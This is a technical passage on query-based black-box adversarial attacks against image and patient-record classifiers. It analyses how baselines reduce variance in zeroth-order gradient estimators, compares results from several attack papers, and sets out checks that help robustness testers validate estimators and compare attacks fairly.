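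Logit scaling and gradient confusion do not change the winning class, so they do not affect label-only attacks, which can succeed with few queries. After 1,000 queries, the untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack of Chen and colleagues had a median L2 perturbation of 0.56 on a CIFAR-10 network, so at least half of its attacks would have met the L2 cap of 1 in Javeri and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, score-based attacks on the defended model succeeded at most 4.2% of the time. This comparison is rough because the networks differ, but a tester who tries only score-based attacks on a model defended this way could greatly overestimate its robustness.

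### Label-only answers

HopSkipJumpAttack starts from an input that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original image by binary search, stopping close to the decision boundary. It estimates the gradient direction there, steps further into the wrong class, and searches for the boundary again.

For the estimate, it queries points at a small distance in B random directions of length one. Each answer φ is +1 if the classifier makes the desired mistake and −1 if it doesn't. Let m now stand for the average of φ over all directions. Since φ² is always 1, subtracting a baseline b gives a second moment of

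E[(φ − b)²] = 1 − 2bm + b².

This is smallest at b = m, where it equals 1 − m². On a flat decision boundary, half of the answers are +1 and m is zero, so even the best baseline does not reduce it.

Away from the boundary, the baseline removes more of the second moment, but the labels also carry less information. The next table compares how many queries it takes to reach the same alignment with labels and with exact scores. It assumes a flat boundary and far fewer queries than dimensions.

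| Mean label, m | Answers of +1 | Second moment left by a perfect baseline | Relative queries, with baseline | Relative queries, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 19% | 4.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 2% | 23.8 | 1,200 |

On the decision boundary, reducing each score to a label multiplies the number of queries needed by only π/2, or about 1.6. Far from the boundary, nearly all the labels are the same, and a baseline saves many queries but can't offset the lack of variation. Moving closer to the boundary works better, and a binary search can do this in only a few queries.

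The search never lands exactly on the boundary, so Chen and colleagues subtract the average label φ̄:

(1/(B − 1)) Σ (φᵢ − φ̄) uᵢ.

This is the leave-one-out estimate from earlier, with labels in place of losses. The paper states that the baseline reduces the variance when the mean label m has a magnitude at least of the order of 1/√B. A direct calculation for high dimension agrees, giving a variance of about 1/B without the baseline and (1 − m²)/(B − 1) with it, so the baseline helps when |m| exceeds 1/√B. For the attack's initial batch of 100 queries, the mean label must be beyond ±0.1, which is a split more uneven than 55 to 45.

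The exact formula in their theorem contains a minor error. The proof measures imbalance as the distance of the mean from ½, which is correct for labels of 0 and 1 but not for −1 and +1. Correcting this raises the guaranteed threshold from about 1/√B to 2/√B but doesn't change how it scales with B.

The search radius affects how uneven the labels are. Under the formula in the main text, the binary search can stop as far from the boundary as a typical perturbation reaches towards it. The mean label could then be as high as 0.68, and a perfect baseline would remove up to 47% of the second moment. The appendix proposes a radius ten times larger, which limits the mean label to about 0.08 and the reduction to less than 1%. In tests on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues varied that radius from a hundredth to a hundred times its proposed value. The baseline improved the estimate's cosine similarity with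 the true gradient, particularly at badly chosen radii that made the labels uneven.

An attacker can't reliably check the condition from a single batch, because even exactly on the boundary, the average of 100 labels typically differs from zero by 0.1, which is the threshold. But subtracting the average when it isn't needed raises the variance by only about 1% with 100 queries, so there is little reason not to subtract it.

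## What attack experiments show and how to check a reported gain

Few attack experiments change only the baseline. Two papers come close, one using handwritten digits and the other using photographs and patient records.

### An averaged baseline on handwritten digits

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu and colleagues attacked a two-layer convolutional network for MNIST digits. The standard attack queried two perturbed images per iteration and subtracted the loss at the current image, f(x). A second version subtracted the average of the two perturbed losses instead. A third also reused queries, with six iterations in its buffer. These are the average numbers of iterations to the first success, over five runs:

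| Optimiser | Centre value, f(x) | Averaged baseline | Averaged baseline and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-AdaZO | 2,330 ± 540 | 1,240 ± 100 | 856 ± 220 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 6,530 ± 1,270 | 3,260 ± 800 | 1,100 ± 280 |

The averaged baseline alone reduced the number of iterations by a factor of 1.87 with R-AdaZO and 2.0 with ZO-AdaMM. Reuse raised these factors to 2.72 and 5.92. If the ± values are standard deviations, the gains from the baseline alone are more than four times their standard errors, so luck in the random directions probably doesn't explain them. However, the paper describes an attack on "a given input image" and doesn't give the number of images attacked. If all five runs attacked the same digit, their spread doesn't measure how the gain varies between images.

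Attackers need to limit queries, and the number of iterations is a poor proxy for that here. The standard attack made three queries per iteration, one of them for f(x), while the averaged baseline needed only two. The averaged baseline alone reduced queries by a factor of 2.8 to 3.0, and adding reuse raised that factor to between 4.1 and 8.9. But the query for f(x) also shows whether the current image fools the network. An attacker who wants to check this after every step needs a third query with either baseline, and the saving in queries is then the same as the saving in iterations.

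Qiu and colleagues also tested reuse without the new baseline, by averaging the last six centre-value estimates. This took 2,330 iterations with R-AdaZO, the same as the standard attack, and 3,690 with ZO-AdaMM. Reuse probably works better with the averaged baseline because an average of only two losses is very inaccurate. If the loss level hardly changes over six iterations, an estimate from a pooled buffer of 12 losses is as accurate as one from 11 directions with a known baseline, whereas the average of six separate two-loss estimates is only as accurate as one from six directions.

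### Why the average did better than a tie

The attack needed about half as many iterations with the average as the baseline as it did with the centre value. For a loss that is linear over the cloud of perturbed inputs, the two baselines give equal variance at equal queries. The centre value had an extra query in this experiment, so the linear model predicts twice as much variance with the average, which could have meant up to twice as many iterations.

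The smoothing radius, σ = 0.5 for all the methods, probably explains the difference. If the pixels run from 0 to 1 and the directions are Gaussian, a typical perturbation changes each pixel by about half the distance from black to white. The average loss over images perturbed this much can be far from f(x). If V is the variance of the losses at the perturbed images and δ is the gap between their average and f(x), the noise per iteration is proportional to (V + δ²)/2 when the baseline is the centre value f(x), and to V when it is the average of two losses. The average is the better baseline once δ exceeds one standard deviation of the losses, and at 1.7 standard deviations it would halve the noise.

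The paper's tests on artificial functions support this explanation. Qiu and colleagues minimised one of these functions, f(x) = ½‖x‖² with 10,000 inputs, using σ = 0.05 and ten perturbed queries per iteration. When every input equals 1, the average loss over the Gaussian perturbations is 12.5 above f(x), but the slope makes the losses vary by only about 5. Using the centre value f(x) as the baseline then leaves 6.5 times as much variance as using the averaged baseline. When every input equals 0.1, the ratio is about 500. The averaged baseline converged faster on this function and on the other three they tried.

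The explanation is less certain for the attack itself, because its settings don't include the distribution of the directions. The paper's proofs use directions of length one. If the attack does too, a radius of 0.5 would change a typical pixel by only 0.018, and the loss might be close to linear after all.

A tester shouldn't expect an averaged baseline to halve the number of queries other attacks need. Qiu and colleagues give 0.001 as the radius the standard method commonly uses, 500 times smaller than the radius in this test. For a quadratic loss, δ shrinks in proportion to σ², while the spread caused by the slope shrinks in proportion to σ. The standard attack might therefore have done as well at a smaller radius. Giving every method the same radius and step size makes a comparison easy to read, but it favours whichever method suits those values.

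### Leave-one-out on photographs and patient records

Jang and colleagues compared their attack with and without a leave-one-out baseline. Each run took 500 steps of 30 queries, or 15,000 queries in total, and aimed for the class that the classifier had considered least likely. Every attack succeeded in both versions, so only the size of the perturbation can reveal a difference:

| | CIFAR-10, no baseline | CIFAR-10, leave-one-out | Patient data, no baseline | Patient data, leave-one-out |
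|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean L-infinity perturbation | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Smoothing radius, σ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Search distribution | Gaussian | Generalised Gaussian | Gaussian | Gaussian |

The perturbation on CIFAR-10 fell by 29%, but the two attacks also differed in their smoothing radius and search distribution. The baseline may still have contributed, perhaps mainly by making a small radius usable. Offset noise grows as 1/σ², so without a baseline the attack would have had about 100 times as much at σ = 0.01 as at σ = 0.1. To separate the effects, an experimenter would need to run the attack with and without the baseline at both radii, using the same search distribution. A competing method that shrinks its radius during the attack reached a mean perturbation of 0.22, which suggests that the radius matters a good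 deal.

The patient data provide the cleaner test because both versions used identical settings, and there the perturbation differed by only 0.01, against a standard deviation of 0.17. If each version attacked a separate set of patients, that difference would reach two standard errors only with about 2,300 patients per version, and the whole test set has 1,597. Attacking the same patients with both versions and comparing the results patient by patient could detect a smaller effect. A small effect would also agree with the theory, since the transform of the patient-data loss leaves little offset near the decision boundary for a baseline to remove.

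A 100% success rate means less when the attack has no cap on the perturbation. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a mean change of 0.20 would be four times the cap of 0.05 that many attacks on photographs use. One competing method had a mean L-infinity perturbation of 1.49, which is larger than the entire 0-to-1 range, so either the images were scaled differently or the attack produced invalid pixel values. The targets were also modest. The CIFAR-10 network classified 75.7% of test images correctly, although it included an early defence called defensive distillation.

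The patient classifier's reported accuracy of 91.1% applies when doctors treat any predicted risk of death above 1.1% as an alarm. The attack had to move that risk across 50% to change which class was more probable, so its results concern a different decision from the one the accuracy figure measures.

Separate tuning complicates the paper's synthetic tests too. On three standard test functions with 500 inputs, 50 samples per step and 400 steps, the leave-one-out baseline reduced the squared distance to the optimum from 0.49 to 0.04, from 0.13 to 0.02 and from 1.95 to 0.23. Jang and colleagues tuned each version separately over the same grid, picking the settings with the lowest average error over 20 runs. This shows which version does better at its best settings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

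On all three functions, the version without a baseline did best with the strongest transform of the objective on the grid, and the version with leave-one-out did best with the weakest. A stronger transform makes the objective steeper relative to its value, so a missing baseline leaves less offset noise. The leave-one-out version didn't need this noise reduction, so its transform could stay closer to the original objective. Because the best values are at the edges of the grid, a wider grid might have changed the size of the gain.

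### Gradient estimation against random search

A better baseline improves a gradient estimator, but a different kind of attack may still need fewer queries. Square Attack, for example, is a random search that starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, as strong as the perturbation limit allows, and then tries random coloured squares.

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) compared such methods with NES, the antithetic-pair attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Consensus-based optimisation, the paper's subject, keeps a population of candidates and moves them towards a weighted average that favours those with the lowest loss. The table gives results for untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs with an L-infinity cap of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The averages include only successful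 attacks.

| Attack | Failures, Inception-v3 | Failures, ResNet-50 | Failures, VGG-16 | Queries, Inception-v3 | Queries, ResNet-50 | Queries, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, low-resolution perturbations | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,388 | 1,044 | 729 |
| Consensus, low-resolution perturbations | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 417 | 250 | 140 |
| Consensus, random squares | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 227 | 96 | 40 |
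| Square Attack | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 197 | 73 | 31 |

Square Attack used 7 to 24 times fewer queries than NES. The Square Attack figures appear to come from its original paper, so the images and network weights may differ. Roith and colleagues themselves ran the consensus method with random squares, and it came close to Square Attack.

Part of this advantage comes from the starting point. Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. NES starts from the original photograph. Its medians of 1,072, 715 and 154 queries are all one more than a multiple of 51, which is consistent with each step using 50 queries to estimate the gradient and one to check for success. At that rate, NES can't succeed in fewer than about 50 queries, however good its estimate is.

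Squares don't help every optimiser. NES failed on 29.6% of images for Inception-v3 when it had to adjust the positions and sizes of 50 squares. A small change in position often changes no pixels, so a gradient estimator with a small radius has little difference to measure.

Changing only the estimator had almost no effect on the number of queries. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Roith and colleagues replaced the loss weights in NES with exponential weights that sum to one and kept the rest of the algorithm. The average went from 1,823 queries to 1,833, while the consensus method needed 494.

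The consensus method lost its lead on a harder task, targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with up to 100,000 queries. It failed on 3.5% of images and averaged 14,478 queries per successful attack, while NES failed on 1.7% and averaged 10,164. A tester who compares methods only on easy, untargeted attacks could therefore choose the wrong one for a harder task.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, found that gradient estimators did better than Square Attack in a different search space. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps. Their attack perturbs the model's compressed representation of the image, called a latent, between the last few steps, and the remaining steps turn the result into a natural-looking picture. They tested 1,000 ImageNet images on eleven classifiers, whose average accuracy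 was 89.4% before any attack:

| Method in the latent space | Accuracy left after at most 360 queries | After at most 720 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandit attack | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

SimBA is a random search that changes one coordinate at a time, and SignHunter flips the signs of whole blocks of coordinates. The best three methods change every latent coordinate in each query. Square Attack works well on pixels largely because convolutional networks are particularly vulnerable to square patterns, but a square in the latent doesn't become a sharp square in the picture. This qualifies what Suya and colleagues concluded, that random search tends to perform best under a fixed perturbation limit. This attack limits the perturbation of the latent at each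 step but sets no limit on the final picture.

Two methods in the same results use different baselines: ZOsignSGD subtracts the centre value, while NES uses antithetic pairs. ZOsignSGD lowered accuracy more than NES in all seven settings that Chen and colleagues tried, including those with extra guidance for the diffusion model. A nearly linear loss would produce this order when both methods use the same number of queries. The benefit is small, though. At 720 queries without guidance, the two methods differ by 0.5 percentage points, about one standard error even if all 11,000 attacks were independent. The methods may also have used different step settings.

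### Checking the estimator

Testers can check much of a claimed improvement before they run an attack. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding, and an error in one makes the results of later ones hard to interpret.

Running the estimator on a function whose smoothed gradient has a known formula tests whether it is unbiased. The sum of the cubes of ten inputs, evaluated at the origin with σ = 0.5, works well. The true gradient is zero, but every entry of the smoothed gradient is 3σ², or 0.75. With ten queries per estimate and a leave-one-out baseline, the average of 10,000 estimates should be within a few hundredths of 0.75 in every entry.

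Common mistakes produce recognisable errors:

| Average entry | Likely mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.675 | Subtracting the batch mean and dividing by N instead of N − 1 |
| 0.833 | Applying leave-one-out to antithetic pairs without leaving out the partner |
| 0.375 | Forgetting to divide by σ |
| 1.5 | Dividing by σ twice |
| −0.75 | Reversing the sign of the loss |

The test matters even more for estimators of other quantities, where the choice of baseline may bias the estimate. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) study an estimator of second derivatives in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*. It multiplies the matrix uuᵀ by the loss minus a baseline. They prove that only the average loss over the cloud keeps the estimator unbiased, because uuᵀ averages to the identity matrix instead of zero. At σ = 0.01, a baseline that is off by 0.01 would shift every second derivative along an axis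 by 100.

A tester can check the estimator by making about a thousand queries around one input and storing the directions and losses. These are enough to calculate the estimator's second moment for any constant baseline b without further queries. The result is an exact parabola in b for any stored data, so the shape alone is not evidence that the code is correct. The minimum should lie close to the average loss, and a baseline that is off by δ should add δ²d/σ² to the second moment. If the increase is very different, the code usually uses a different radius than intended or directions of length one.

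The parabola also predicts how much a new baseline can help. If f(x) is already near the lowest point, replacing it with an average will help very little. For the MNIST attack, this plot would show whether f(x) was far from the average loss at σ = 0.5.

You can estimate the variance at one input without knowing the true gradient by drawing many pairs of independent estimates and taking half the average squared distance between the two in each pair. With leave-one-out and N queries, the variance should halve whenever N − 1 doubles. In the linear CIFAR-10 example, it falls from 106 with 30 queries to 53 with 59. If it falls more slowly, the estimates probably share something they shouldn't, such as a random seed or a buffer of old queries. This check can't detect bias, because a bias common to both estimates cancels in their difference.

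**Alignment.** Bias does show up when a model with readable gradients is queried exactly as the attack would query it and each estimate is compared with the gradient from backpropagation. With 50 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and a leave-one-out baseline, the cosine between the two should be about 0.125 if the loss is nearly linear. A random direction typically has a cosine of ±0.018 with the gradient, so one measurement is unreliable, but an average over 100 images is accurate to about 0.002. Without a baseline, the expected cosine in the earlier example, where the loss is 2, is only 0.0006, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with 100 images.

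Repeating the measurement at several stages of an attack helps, because the offset and the curvature both change on the way to the decision boundary. A cosine that stops rising as N grows suggests smoothing bias, rounding or a defence that alters the scores. A cosine well above the prediction may come from a guessed gradient or a smaller search space rather than from the baseline.

### Checking the attack

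Methods should be compared at equal query counts, including queries for the centre value, for checking success and for measuring a guessed gradient. Each method also needs the same opportunity to tune its radius, step size and number of samples, on images that the final test doesn't use. To isolate the effect of a baseline, a tester should run the attack with and without it over the whole grid of settings and report the results at shared settings. The report should also compare each version at its own best settings, which shows whether the baseline is worth adopting.

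A comparison at equal query counts is still unfair if one attack has more information. Suya and colleagues gave an older attack the surrogate models that a newer attack already used, and this overturned the newer paper's claim that its attack was better. They also adapted attacks to services that return only a few top scores. The adapted attacks outperformed earlier ones with that kind of access, but did worse than attacks that use only the predicted label, even though the label gives less information. A tester who has scores should therefore include a label-only attack in the comparison.

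Copying a competing attack's results from its paper is also risky. For SimBA with perturbations built from smooth waves, the original paper reported 97.8% success on Inception-v3 with an average of 1,283 queries. When Roith and colleagues ran the published code, it succeeded on 86.9% of images with an average of 2,112 queries, and the perturbations were larger. They suspect a mismatch in the setup, possibly different images. A gap of 11 percentage points could easily hide the effect of a new baseline or be mistaken for one.

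Averaging queries over successful attacks alone can make a method look efficient when it fails on difficult images. Roith and colleagues tested attacks that may change only one pixel. On Inception-v3, a random search with occasional very large jumps averaged 32 queries per success, compared with 1,131 for the consensus method. But the random search fooled the model on only 4.3% of the images, while the consensus method fooled it on 7.5%. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, the consensus method has the lower average, at about 9,300 queries compared with 9,600 for the random search.

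Plotting the share of images fooled against the number of queries avoids this problem. The plot also shows whether a method gains early, late or throughout. If the curves for both methods reach 100%, as they would in the tests by Jang and colleagues, a smaller perturbation limit will make the differences visible.

Both methods should attack the same images, because then only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the attack succeeds on 40 only with the new baseline and on 20 only with the old one. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of √60/1,000, or 0.77 points. This is reasonably good evidence of an improvement. Repeating the test with new random directions would show how much of the difference is due to chance in choosing them.

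An adversarial image should also still fool the model after it is saved. Chen and colleagues ran a label-only attack in the latent space for comparison and found that more queries made it less effective, with ResNet-50's accuracy rising from 37.9% after 360 queries to 45.2% after 7,200. The attack's images lie on the decision boundary, and more queries move them along it towards the original photograph. Rounding their pixels to 8-bit values returned many of them to the original class.

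Running the same attack loop with the exact gradient, on a model that allows it, shows how many steps the attack would need without estimation noise. If the exact gradient also fails on an image, the cause may be the loss, the step size or the perturbation limit, and a better baseline is unlikely to help. If the exact gradient succeeds in 20 steps where the estimate needs 200, less noise could save many queries.

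Query-based attacks can outperform a standard gradient-based attack. Roith and colleagues tested both on an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, with an L-infinity cap of 0.3. Projected gradient descent with exact gradients reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. Their consensus method, with a million queries per image over five runs, reduced it to 88.53%, and Square Attack reduced it to 88.25% with a similar budget. A stronger gradient-based attack reduced it to 88.0%. Testers should therefore give the gradient-based attack several random starts and count an image as vulnerable if any attack fools it. If queries beat exact gradients by much more than a percentage point or two, the most likely cause is a defence that makes the backpropagated gradient unreliable, which also makes the alignment measured on that model unreliable.
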